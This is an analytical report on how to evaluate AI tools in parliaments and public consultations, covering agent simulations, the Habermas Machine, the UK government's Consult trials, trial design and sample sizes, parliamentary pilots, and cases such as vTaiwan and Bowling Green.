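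Novelli and colleagues suggest checking the model by simulating a past event, such as a vote by residents on part of a city's budget, and comparing the prediction with what happened. One match would be weak evidence, because a model with dozens of adjustable settings can get a single result right for the wrong reasons. A harder test is to fix the settings and then predict an event the modellers have not used. Their article is a proposal and reports no results. They recommend real data over simulation for studying what follows an assembly, including how people react to the assembly's published report, so a parliament would not learn much about measured legitimacy from a simulation.

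Srinivasan and Patapati (2025), in *Democracy-in-Silico*, simulated a society of 17 AI agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. Each agent had a detailed personality, with traumatic memories and hidden aims. They debated and passed laws over ten sessions, with a budget crisis in the fourth and a water shortage in the ninth.

A program searched the agents' speech and writing for signs of clinging to power, such as a proposal to ban the minority party from a debate, and combined them into an index weighted by severity. The index averaged 1.85 under weak rules and free debate, 0.92 when the agents had a charter of principles, and 0.45 when an AI mediator also guided the debate. The number of laws they passed rose from two to nine.

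This is poor evidence about human parliaments. The charter instructed the legislators and the prime minister to put public welfare first, among other things, and they may have talked less about power simply because they were following those instructions. Srinivasan and Patapati report no results for a mediator without the charter, so the mediator's separate effect is unknown. They also acknowledge that they ran each version only a few times, and they did not compare the agents with real legislators.

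Other research suggests that simulated citizens can predict some things about real ones. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built an AI agent from each transcript. The agents reproduced their subjects' survey answers 85% as accurately as the subjects reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's simulated answers varied less than real ones and shifted with small changes to the prompt. Newer models may do better, but the designer of an assembly needs to predict how opinions will change after a weekend of argument, which is harder than predicting the opinions people already hold.

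### The Habermas Machine

The best-known laboratory test of AI in deliberation is now mainly of historical interest, because it took place in 2023 and used Chinchilla, a model several generations old. Researchers at Google DeepMind published it in *Science* in 2024. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding.

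Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

1. Each member of a small group wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to choose which drafts to show.
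4. The participants ranked those drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system produced revised statements by the same method. The participants ranked these, then chose between the original winner and the new one.

The whole process took about 15 minutes per question. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators more than 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). If the two had been equally good, the figure would have been about 50%. The human mediators were ordinary participants given that role, so the result does not show that the machine could outperform a trained professional.

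Groups were also less divided after using the machine, and their views converged more than in discussions without a mediator. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minorities more weight than that. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The same team replicated the main findings with a demographically representative British sample.

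The critics mostly object to what the machine is designed to achieve. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises three critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and counting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández warn that treating disagreement as a technical problem depoliticises it. Tessler and colleagues would accept part of the second critique, since they note that designers could change the counting rule to give minorities more influence.

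If a group's opinions move closer together, the minority may have heard a good argument or may have given up. A trial that measures only agreement would count both as a success. To tell these apart, researchers could also ask the minority whether the group's final statement represents them, and ask everybody for their opinions again a month later.

*Habermolt* (2026) gives each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. With an AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how many can take part. Testing representatives requires a different comparison, because a representative may accurately reflect its owner's opinion at the start but not how the owner would respond to the other side. Researchers could have some owners take part in the same discussion themselves, then compare their final positions with those of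 their representatives.

### Consult and the blind comparison

Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, does almost the same job as the housing committee's model. It first reads all the responses to a consultation question and lists the common themes. Officials edit the list, and Consult then marks which themes appear in each response.

Its first live trial was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew over 2,000 responses to six questions. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe how six officials divided up the responses, looked at the themes Consult had assigned, and corrected them. The evaluators then measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines two things:

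- **precision**, the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted;
- **recall**, the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a reviewer finds themes A, B and C in a response and Consult finds only A and B, precision is 1, recall is two thirds and the F1 score is 0.8. The average F1 score in Scotland was 0.76. Reviewers changed nothing in 60% of responses, and the median check took 23 seconds.

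Consult was bad at identifying arguments that did not fit its list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. The officials were partly responsible, because they had helped to shorten Consult's original list, which they later found had contained most of the missing arguments.

Makinson and colleagues stress that the corrections barely changed the ranking of themes, but on the question they chose as an illustration, the top two changed places. Consult had found theme A in 318 responses and theme B in 277. After the corrections, A had 250 and B had 329, which would have changed the answer given to a minister who asked for the public's main concern.

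Reviewers in the Scottish trial saw Consult's answers first, which may have swayed them, so it was also not a true parallel run. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers a similar tool, which the department tested both with human analysts who saw the AI's output first and in blind tests, where they worked without seeing it.

| Test | Did reviewers see the AI's answer first? | F1, AI and person | F1, two people |
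|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scotland | Yes | 0.76 | 0.81 (an earlier trial) |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Transport tool, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | – |
| Transport tool, blind tests | No | 0.75 | – |

In live use, the transport tool also found 90% of the final themes, but in the blind test it found only about 75% of the themes that people had identified independently. The two tests used different questions, so the tool's influence on reviewers may explain only part of each gap. An agreement score of 0.93 is still hard to interpret without knowing what the reviewers saw first.

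The disability benefits trial was much larger. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult agreed with a reviewer more closely than two reviewers agreed with each other. This is encouraging, although the two levels of agreement come from separate rounds of review.

Two people reviewed each response submitted through a campaign website. Consult's scores against them were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers' score against each other was about 0.48. In a second round with one reviewer per response, Consult's score rose to 0.86. Better themes, different responses or more trusting reviewers could each explain the rise, so a committee should find out the cause before relying on the higher figure.

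Another comparison made Consult look better than it should. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a government announcement, reports that on a review of the water industry, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But Consult had two groups to match, and each group had only one. A tool that matched each group only 59% of the time, independently, would match at least one of them 83% of the time, because 1 − 0.41² = 0.83. The F1 scores in the same announcement are a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

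Consult sorted more than 50,000 water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per response, they would have covered about 7%. The government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* projects a saving of 75,000 working days a year, worth £20 million. But the government also estimates that it now spends £20 million in total on this analysis, so Consult could save that much only if the remaining human work cost nothing.

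That work can be considerable. Officials in Scotland found it so demanding to agree the themes that Makinson and colleagues judged the process unsustainable. The Incubator for AI says officials still had to read all 800 responses to a consultation on digital inclusion to write their report. As of September 2026, the incubator was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and planned a wider rollout in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

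The housing committee could learn more from a smaller test. Two groups of staff would each analyse the same random sample of comments without seeing the model's work. A third person, who does not know which analysis came from the model, would then settle the disagreements. The test should cover the whole process because errors accumulate. For example, if a theme is missing from the list, no comments can be counted under it. The Department for Transport cites an experiment in which models chose the themes as well as assigning them to comments, and the best F1 score was only 0.45.

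### Randomised and stepped introduction

A parallel run can't show whether staff stop reading comments once they rely on the model, because nobody is relying on it yet. To find that out, a parliament has to let some committees use it.

Suppose 12 committees want the tool. The parliament draws lots to put them into four groups of three, and one group starts each quarter. Every committee has the tool within a year, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

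The comparison with committees that don't use the tool matters because results can change for other reasons. Suppose the share of respondents who feel that a committee understood them rises from 60% to 68% where staff use the tool, but also from 60% to 65% where they don't, perhaps because this year's bills are less controversial. A before-and-after study would put the tool's effect at eight points instead of three. Choosing by lot which committees go first prevents a similar error, since those that volunteer are often the best run.

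With only twelve committees, however, one scandal could distort the result. Staff may also keep using the tool after moving to a committee that is not supposed to have it yet. The design does not work for a tool that reaches everybody at once, such as a chatbot on parliament's public website.

### What to measure

Time is often the easiest outcome to measure. The government's announcement about the water review also cites a trial as evidence that Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, could save officials two weeks a year. That figure would be useful to a finance ministry, but staff could save just as much time by ignoring half the comments. A trial in a democratic institution therefore needs at least one measure of how well the institution serves citizens, such as the share of arguments that never reach the committee.

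An average score can hide the most important failures. If 990 of 1,000 responses make a common argument and ten make a rare one, a tool that labels every common argument correctly but misses every rare one still has an average F1 score of 0.99. The committee should therefore report the score for rare arguments separately.

The choice of outcome can also determine whether a trial finds any effect. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave some people in divisive online conversations an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase their messages. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. Policy positions didn't change, so a trial that measured only those would have found no effect.

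### How many people

A parliament wants to know whether an AI mediator raises the share of people who accept an assembly's decision from 50% to 55%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each arm of the trial is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

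The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With *p*₁ = 0.50 and *p*₂ = 0.55, the trial needs about 1,560 people with the mediator and 1,560 without.

This assumes that each person's answer is independent, but people who deliberate together influence one another. Suppose they meet in groups of 20, and differences between groups account for 5% of the variation in answers. The parliament then has to multiply the sample by

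1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95.

The trial would need about 3,040 people in each arm, or 152 groups of 20, for a total of over 6,000. With groups of five and the same correlation, it would need only about 1,870 people per arm, but a discussion among five people may be a different experience from one among 20.

Few assemblies are that large. With 100 people in each arm, all answering independently, a trial can reliably detect only a rise of about 19 points or more. If such a trial finds no significant difference, the mediator may still have a useful effect or a harmful one. Several parliaments could pool their results, or one parliament could choose a question that needs fewer people.

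Undeclared AI use in the comparison arm increases the number of people the trial needs. If 40% of that arm privately uses an equally good tool, the difference shrinks from five points to three, and the parliament needs about 4,330 people per arm before allowing for groups.

In a parallel run, the committee has to check about 300 randomly chosen arguments and find no misses to be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 1% of arguments. Random checks can easily miss rare arguments. If only four of the 4,000 comments make a particular point, a random check of 400 comments has about a one in three chance of including any of them. The committee can improve its chances by also searching for unusual comments.

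### How long, and who evaluates

A trial should last long enough to include the hard cases. For the housing committee, that means at least one controversial bill and one organised letter-writing campaign. It should also outlast the early period when staff are curious about the tool and check its output carefully. The evaluator can test whether they still check carefully by adding known mistakes to the output. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 in the first month and 20 of 50 in the sixth, they are checking much less carefully. The evaluator must remove any planted mistakes the reviewers missed before anyone uses the results.

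Early data may not represent later data. In the disability benefits trial, officials had to agree the themes before the consultation closed. The Incubator for AI therefore checked another 200 responses to each question afterwards, and agreement was slightly higher, at 0.849. The institution should also fix the end date in advance, because a team that stops when the figures look good will often mistake a chance result for a real effect.

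The people who built Consult also evaluated it, and the transport department helped to develop the tool it assessed. Their work still has some value. The incubator published Consult's code and reported that the tool failed to spot missing themes. After the Scottish trial it promised to have two people review each response, and it did so for part of the benefits trial. But builders who evaluate their own tools have some freedom to decide what counts as success. Makinson and colleagues said there is no agreed definition of a good F1 score, cited websites with standards ranging from 0.7 to 0.9, and called 0.76 generally good. An outside evaluator with a threshold fixed beforehand could not have chosen which standard to apply.

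Suppliers have even more freedom. Google, whose models run the transport tool, advertises "up to 90% accuracy (various measures used)". A buyer can't tell from this that the tool found about 75% of the themes in the blind tests.

A reader of a finished evaluation can look for these signs of trouble:

| Problem | What it looks like in the report | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison group | Results "since the launch", or a survey of users only | Results from similar offices without the tool |
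| An outcome unrelated to democratic quality | Minutes, pounds or user satisfaction in every headline | Missed arguments, and who made them |
| Evaluation by the vendor | "Up to" figures, unnamed measures, no failed tests | The full data and an outside analysis |
| Undeclared use in the comparison group | Staff without the tool suddenly work faster or write alike | An anonymous survey of AI use in both groups |

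### Experimenting on citizens

A committee can't get individual consent from everyone who answers a consultation, so it needs other safeguards. For a parallel run, a public notice and good protection of personal data are probably enough, because the AI's output has no effect. Once the output can affect the result, the institution should tell people about the AI before they respond, and an ethics committee from outside the project should review the plan.

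Good trial design sometimes conflicts with openness. To compare two summaries fairly, the people rating them should not know which one an AI wrote. Volunteers can agree to this in advance and find out afterwards which one it was. But a parliament should not hide the AI's role in a real decision, since people can't object to a procedure they don't know about.

Vulnerable people need protection from a bad tool, but if the trial leaves them out, nobody learns whether the tool works for them. Nava addressed this by starting with the specialists who help people apply for benefits, so that early mistakes would not affect applicants. A parliament could next run the tool on old submissions from the groups most at risk, and have their representatives help judge the results, before using it on new submissions.

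Evaluators also need enough people from each group. The Department for Transport found no systematic bias in its tool across 3,612 responses, but it had recruited the respondents through an online survey platform. Only seven had no formal qualifications and 11 were aged 70 or over, so the department could not analyse either group. The disability benefits trial used real responses and is more convincing. Reviewers judged that the list of themes did not cover 4.41% of responses from people with a health condition or disability and 4.39% of those from people without one. Neither test could include people who found the consultation too difficult to answer.

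People should also be able to choose a human alternative, such as having an official read their comments or lead their discussion. Offering this choice means the trial needs more participants. If a fifth of the people offered the AI mediator choose a human instead, a five-point benefit for the rest averages out to four points overall, and the required sample rises from 1,560 to about 2,440 per arm. Leaving out the people who refuse would keep the sample smaller, but the results would be misleading. Those people may be the ones who trust the government least, and without them the mediator would look more popular than it is. The human alternative also has to be a realistic option, which it hardly is if a resident can have an AI-led discussion tomorrow but must wait six weeks for a human-led one.

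## Running pilots in parliaments and public consultations

Parliaments have mostly tested AI by giving a tool to members and staff and watching how they use it. This is easier to organise than a blind comparison or a stepped introduction. It can show whether people want the tool, but not whether it improves their work.

### Four parliaments

| Parliament | Users | Tasks | Main safeguards | Length | Evaluation |
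|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland (Pia) | Members, their staff, party group staff, parliamentary officials | Mainly work on committee papers | Swiss hosting, no training on users' data, nothing classified above "internal" | About a year from September 2026 | Review of use, possible tasks and the market |
| European Parliament (EPGenAI Hub) | Members, assistants, staff | Speeches, questions, amendments | Approved models in a controlled environment | In testing in July 2026 | No public criteria known |
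| US House of Representatives | 40 licences in 2023, up to 6,000 staff from 2025 | At first only research and evaluation, later office work | Approved products only, limits on non-public data | One year for the 2025 pilot | Progress reports, no public comparison known |
| Italian Chamber of Deputies | Research staff, deputies and the public, with one tool each | Legislative research, drafting amendments, answering questions about deputies | A separate tool for each group of users | Prototypes presented in July 2025 | No public comparison known |

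Switzerland has the clearest plan. Its parliament used to have no rules on members' use of chatbots. Fichter (2026), in *Welche Sprachmodelle stecken hinter der neuen "KI" für das Bundesparlament?*, reports hearing of members who uploaded confidential committee papers to ChatGPT and Claude. The Parliamentary Services, which run its administration, had explained that members were free to carry out their mandate as they chose.

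A committee of the lower house then asked for an official AI assistant, although nine members opposed it. The request, in datenrecht.ch's *Motion SPK-N (25.3530)*, calls for an open-source model that runs in Switzerland and draws on federal databases. The committee worried that members of parliament would leak sensitive information, that foreign tools would give answers biased against Swiss interests, and that parliament would come to depend on foreign technology.

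Pia, which members first used in the autumn session of 2026, addresses some of these worries better than others. Swisscom, the national telecoms company, runs it on Swiss servers, which greatly reduces the risk of leaks. But Swiss hosting doesn't reduce bias in the models, which come from Alibaba, Google and Mistral and have had no further training for parliamentary work. Dependence is a smaller problem than with an ordinary chatbot, because Swisscom can keep running a downloaded model even if its maker withdraws it. Fichter notes that Pia does not offer Apertus, a fully open model built by Swiss universities. Pia also can't look up current data, so it falls short of the assistant the committee asked for.

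The pilot may cost up to 150,000 francs. According to ICTjournal's *L'assistante IA «Pia» fait son entrée au Parlement* (2026), the Parliamentary Services will study how people use Pia, and parliament will then decide whether to continue. A permanent system would require a public tender. This requirement is useful because it stops the pilot from becoming permanent by default, but the Services do not appear to have said what result would count as failure.

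Usage figures alone will be hard to interpret. If few members open Pia next summer, the rest may have no need for AI, or may prefer ChatGPT because it can search the web. An anonymous survey of which tools members use could distinguish between these explanations. The Services could also run a blind comparison of summaries of old committee files, some written by Pia and some by an official. It is too early for results. On 1 December, Inside IT's *Bund gibt Einblicke in die Arbeit der Parlaments-KI* (2026) reported that Pia had been in use for only a few weeks and that a member had submitted a formal question about it.

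The Swiss Parliamentary Library has been working on a less risky use of AI, suggesting topic labels for parliamentary business. Its staff index several thousand items a year in three languages, using more than 200 labels, according to the IPU's *Federal Assembly of Switzerland embeds trust at the heart of technology* (2026). Librarians can correct wrong suggestions, and the corrections provide a running record of the AI's accuracy.

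AI use was already heavier at the European Parliament, where about 2,100 people, or 20% of staff, were using it every day by July 2026, according to PCWPlus' *Saját AI-platformot kap az Európai Parlament*. The Parliament was testing its own AI platform to keep their drafts out of uncontrolled chatbots, and hoped to open it more widely in September. tportal's *AI halucinacije i izmišljeni zakoni brinu Bruxelles* (2026) reports that new rules for members were also on the way.

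How well the platform protects members' documents may depend on which model they pick. Monitor's *Evropski poslanci bodo začeli uporabljati umetno inteligenco* (2026) explains that the test version includes three open models, while ChatGPT and Claude are available through outside services. A draft amendment sent to one of those services leaves the platform, so the Parliament has to rely on its contract with the supplier to protect it. When members choose a model, they should be able to see whether it sends their text outside the platform.

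The US House of Representatives has approved AI product by product. In April 2023 its digital office obtained 40 licences for the paid version of ChatGPT. That June the House's chief administrative officer allowed offices to use only this version, with its privacy settings on, for research and evaluation. Staff could paste in only text that was already public. In March 2024 the House banned Microsoft's Copilot because it might send data to cloud services the House had not approved. The House adopted a general AI policy in September 2024. A year later the Speaker, Mike Johnson, announced a one-year pilot of Copilot, with stronger data protection, for up to 6,000 staff.

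The House could end its ban on Copilot once a safer version existed, because each decision covered a particular product and use. The first trial was also small enough to limit the damage from a leak. But the number of licences then grew 150-fold, and the House has published much more about which tools staff may use than about how well those tools work.

The Italian Chamber of Deputies built AI tools with researchers. It invited proposals from universities and research groups in 2024 and presented three prototypes in July 2025. Norma helps the Chamber's staff research legislation, MSE helps deputies draft amendments, and DepuChat answers the public's questions about deputies. Because the tools are separate, the Chamber can set different conditions for expanding each one. An official can correct Norma's mistakes before a deputy sees them, but DepuChat might tell a voter that a deputy supported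 a bill the deputy had opposed. The Chamber could reasonably expand Norma while keeping DepuChat in testing.

### Who should oversee a pilot

The IPU (2024) advises parliaments to begin with small pilots that have clear benefits and manageable risks. It says a board should supervise them, either a new one for AI or an existing one. Below the board, IPU's *Strategic actions towards AI governance* proposes a body responsible for IT and data science, an ethics committee, and a role for the departments that will use the system.

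The board approves the policy, manages the research budget, supervises each project from start to finish and deals with ethical problems. It also decides in advance when the parliament should retire a system. Few of the pilots described here have a public rule for this. The IPU also recommends clear metrics for success.

One weakness of this structure is that the board that funds a project also judges it. A parliament could instead ask its national audit office or a university to evaluate the project, and publish the findings before the board votes on expansion. Small parliaments may also struggle to fill so many bodies. They could share an ethics committee or an evaluator with neighbouring parliaments, especially if they use the same tool.

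### Fifty cases of AI in public participation

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) gives the broadest picture of AI in consultations, covering 50 cases in 22 countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, produced the study with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that helped to pay for it. Governments most often used AI to analyse comments, answer residents' questions and translate.

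The OECD found 50 cases through desk research. Of these, 32 were pilots or one-off projects, and most took place at the local level. The OECD warns that its findings do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation. Projects that nobody publicised, including some that failed, are probably missing.

In announcing a shorter version, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) is more upbeat, saying that AI can make participation more accessible, scalable and effective. The cases show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. The announcement's first example is Cambridge in England, where the council team that used an AI tool estimated that it halved the time needed to analyse comments on neighbourhood design. The estimate does not cover whether the faster analysis was as good.

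The OECD does not say how many cases had a comparison group. None of the four consultations described below appears to have had one, so their results can't show what would have happened without AI.

Finland's use of Polis, a platform for mapping opinion, comes closer to staged deployment. Sitra, a public innovation fund, began in 2023 with local trials in five regions, which drew more than 12,000 people. In 2024 it ran its first national consultation on the platform, with over 18,000 participants. Sitra had a chance to adapt the software to Finnish and make it easier to use. The OECD does not mention a result that would have stopped the expansion, so Sitra may not have set conditions for moving from one stage to the next.

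### vTaiwan, the earlier model

Many of these projects borrow from vTaiwan, which volunteer programmers and the Taiwanese government started in 2014 and 2015. They used Polis, which shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. People can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's, which removes the usual place for insults. The software then groups people who voted alike. Polis did this with fairly simple statistics, years before today's language models.

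Polis can also look for statements that appeal across the groups. For each group *g*, it estimates the share who agree as

*p*<sub>*g*</sub> = (*a*<sub>*g*</sub> + 1)/(*n*<sub>*g*</sub> + 2),

where *a*<sub>*g*</sub> is the number who agreed and *n*<sub>*g*</sub> the number who voted. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme result. It then multiplies the groups' shares together.

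Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree with a statement, 83% of all participants support it, but its score is about 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 70% of each group supports scores about 0.49 and ranks higher, despite less support overall. The method therefore protects a minority that votes alike, but not one that is too small or scattered for the software to identify as a group.

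In 2015 vTaiwan's organisers asked the public how the government should regulate Uber. Supporters and opponents of the company agreed on several points, including the need for proper passenger insurance. Officials put these points to Uber and the taxi industry in a public meeting, and the government drew on them for new rules in 2016. By 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, and its supporters said the government had acted on about 80% of them.

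vTaiwan later lost much of its influence. It depended on volunteers and on ministers who were willing to bring it questions, and the government never had to act on the results. It survives as a volunteer community, but most online participation moved to Join, a government platform. On Join, a petition with 5,000 signatures obliges the responsible ministry to reply, though the ministry can still refuse the request.

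### Bowling Green

In early 2025 the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted the area to be like in 25 years. Over about a month, 7,890 people submitted nearly 4,000 usable ideas through Polis and cast more than a million votes on them. Moderators removed unsuitable ideas before others could vote on them. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then used its Gemini models to sort the ideas by subject and summarise where residents agreed. The organisers published the results, so residents could compare the summary with the votes.

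More than 80% of voters agreed on 2,370 of the ideas. This was encouraging in a politically divided country, but several features of the process made agreement easier. Participants chose to take part and may have differed from those who did not. They cast an average of about 130 votes each, so a typical idea received about 260 votes, from only 3% of participants.

An idea can also pass an 80% threshold when a minority unanimously rejects it. If 15% of voters all reject an idea and 95% of the others support it, total support is still just under 81%. Residents also didn't have to choose between ideas when they voted. Most people would like more medical specialists in town, but no county can prioritize 2,370 things. A second round could have given each resident an imaginary budget to divide among the most popular proposals.

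The ideas went to people working on the county's 25-year plan, who could use them, but it's hard to identify a decision that the consultation changed. Over such a long period, officials could also easily forget awkward proposals.

### Engaged California

California launched its programme in February 2025. It had planned to start with social media and young people, but after the Los Angeles fires that January it asked affected residents about recovery instead. They signed up online, suggested priorities and commented on options. AI helped group the comments, and state staff reviewed the results before passing them to officials. In a later round, the state asked its employees how to make government more efficient.

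*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that rebuilding after the fires was so complex that only AI could do the necessary analysis at scale. That seems too strong, since 125 British reviewers worked through nearly 88,000 responses on disability benefits in the trial of Consult. AI makes such work faster and cheaper, which is reason enough to try it, especially when people are waiting to rebuild their homes.

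The change of topic gave the programme an urgent question and a group of people with a clear stake in the answer. It also made the effect on policy harder to measure, because residents, insurers, the city, the county and the state were all pressing for changes at once. If officials speed up building permits, nobody can tell how much the online consultation contributed. A public list of the recommendations, with the responsible official's name and reply beside each, would at least show which ones the government had considered.

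### The French conventions

France held its first national citizens' convention, on climate, in 2019 and 2020. The second met between December 2022 and April 2023 to consider whether the law should allow assisted dying. Its 185 members, residents chosen by lot, met nine times, heard experts and discussed the question in small groups. They recommended allowing both assisted suicide and euthanasia under certain conditions.

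AI was used only after the convention, when the civic technology company Make.org released Panoramic in 2024 to answer the public's questions about it. In an interview with Democracy Technologies, Make.org's David Mas explained that Panoramic searches the recordings and the final report by meaning, then gives the 30 to 50 most relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented answers less likely, but Mas accepted that the tool sometimes misses things. Make.org tested it before release, and researchers from two French institutions were studying whether its summaries were biased.

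The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who sat on the convention's governance committee, raised a more basic problem in the same interview. The cameras had recorded the experts in the full sessions but apparently not the citizens in their small groups. Panoramic therefore mostly repeated what experts had told the convention. Even a perfect summariser would have done the same, because much of the citizens' discussion was missing from its material.

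Mas suggested recording the small groups and publishing anonymous summaries. Landemore asked about publishing the actual exchanges with the names removed, but Mas replied that people call each other by name and that the way they speak can identify them. Recording might also make participants less frank about subjects such as a parent's death. Organisers could test this by recording some groups and not others, then asking participants in both how freely they spoke.

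The convention probably influenced policy more than the AI did. President Macron's government proposed a law in 2024 and called the citizens back for a weekend to explain where it had departed from their advice. The government avoided the term "assisted suicide", for example, and did not follow their recommendations on minors. The National Assembly first passed a version in May 2025.

| Case | Who took part | What the AI or software did | Who checked it | Did a decision change? |
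|---|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | At least 900 people | Grouped people by their votes | Volunteers and officials | Yes, the government used the points of agreement in new rules |
| Bowling Green, 2025 | 7,890 residents | Sorted and summarised nearly 4,000 ideas | Moderators screened the ideas, and the public could compare the summary with the votes | Unclear, the ideas fed into a long-term plan |
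| Engaged California, 2025 | People affected by the fires, through open sign-up | Helped to group comments | State staff | Unclear, officials received the results |
| French convention on the end of life, 2022–23 | 185 residents chosen by lot | Answered questions about the debates afterwards | The developer, with researchers studying bias | The convention influenced the bill, but the AI came too late to do so |

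The two oldest cases had the clearest effects on policy, and neither used language models in the deliberation itself. But older projects have had more time to affect policy, and in both cases a government had a specific law to write. A county that asks about the next 25 years is less likely to get an answer it can act on immediately. The difference in results therefore does not show that newer AI makes consultations less effective.

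### Where consultations go wrong

In many consultations, officials don't have to respond to the results. In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. The Good Lobby (2026), which campaigns for wider access to policymaking, complains that the EU has many channels for public comment but often can't guarantee that the comments affect a decision. AI can worsen this problem by making comments cheaper to collect without giving officials more reason to respond.

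Promising too much is also risky. Macron told the climate convention that its proposals would go directly to parliament, a referendum or regulation. Landemore says the constitution did not allow this. Organisers of the second convention reminded members so often of their lack of decision-making power that Landemore expected it to have little influence. A government can avoid both mistakes by promising only what it controls, such as a written reply to each recommendation within three months.

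Summaries can also lose minority views. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary might group them under a general category such as "community impact". A rule that keeps only themes found in at least 5% of comments would also drop them, because 5% of 10,000 is 500. But if the neighbourhood sent 220 comments in total, 91% of them raised the same concern. Breaking the results down by area would make this obvious, if the organisers had asked people where they lived.

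Weinberg recommends showing participants how the AI classified their comments and letting them correct the classifications before the summary reaches decision-makers. Even if only 3% of 10,000 participants looked, they would check 300 classifications. But they would probably be the most confident and least busy participants, so staff would still need to check a random sample, including comments in every language. Participants also can't tell from their own comments whether the summary overstates agreement among everyone else.

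Finally, pilots can stop when the money or the volunteers run out. The OECD reports that public bodies often have limited or irregular funding and staff for public participation. Some pilots ought to end, and the OECD regards early, cheap failure as one of the benefits of experimenting. But work is wasted when a project ends before anyone has evaluated it, or when a good one has no budget for the following year. An institution can reduce this risk by setting aside money for evaluation at the start and scheduling the final decision before the next budget.

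### Tools or institutional capacity

Weinberg argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist, but that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern them, meaning skilled staff, sound procurement rules, the ability to audit systems, and a suitable legal framework.

In the typical failure, according to this argument, a public body with few technical staff writes a vague specification, which the supplier interprets in its own favour. The contract promises accountability in terms that nobody can enforce. The body may have a right to inspect the system, but it waives this right or lacks the staff to use it. The supplier ends up deciding which comments to highlight and how to frame the choices, without a mandate from voters. Weinberg adds that AI for deliberation has no international certification system, whereas election technology at least has international norms for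 monitoring.

Weinberg proposes spending more on staff, common standards and open-source platforms. Independent testers would check that an AI summariser preserves rare and dissenting views at least about as well as people do, and institutions could not use one that failed. This test is useful because it compares AI with the existing procedure. It would also need a minimum standard, because if human analysts miss half the rare arguments, an AI that misses about as many could pass.

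The Swiss experience partly supports Weinberg. Members were using chatbots before parliament had rules or a secure alternative, and providing one took a committee motion, a budget, a supplier and a guide to responsible use. Bowling Green's experience is more mixed. The county government ran a large consultation using expertise from Google and other outside organisations, which suggests that a small public body can run a first pilot without employing its own AI specialists. But it may not be able to repeat the exercise if its partners lose interest, and it is poorly placed to judge their software.

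Weinberg goes too far in saying that the problem has no technical solution. The same article lists technical faults in current summarisers, which smooth over disagreements and favour the way majority-language speakers frame an issue. Better models and tests could reduce both. Capacity isn't enough either, because a ministry with excellent auditors can still ignore what the public tells it. The OECD names lack of political will as one reason consultations have little effect.

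Other critics doubt that technology is the right remedy. The OECD itself rejects the idea that AI offers a "quick fix" for problems such as the gap between consultations and decisions. People also deliberate partly to understand one another, which they can't do by each sending a comment to a machine. Speed can work against reflection too. In Weinberg's example, using AI to process 50,000 responses in 48 hours to meet a government deadline would leave no time to ask participants what they meant.

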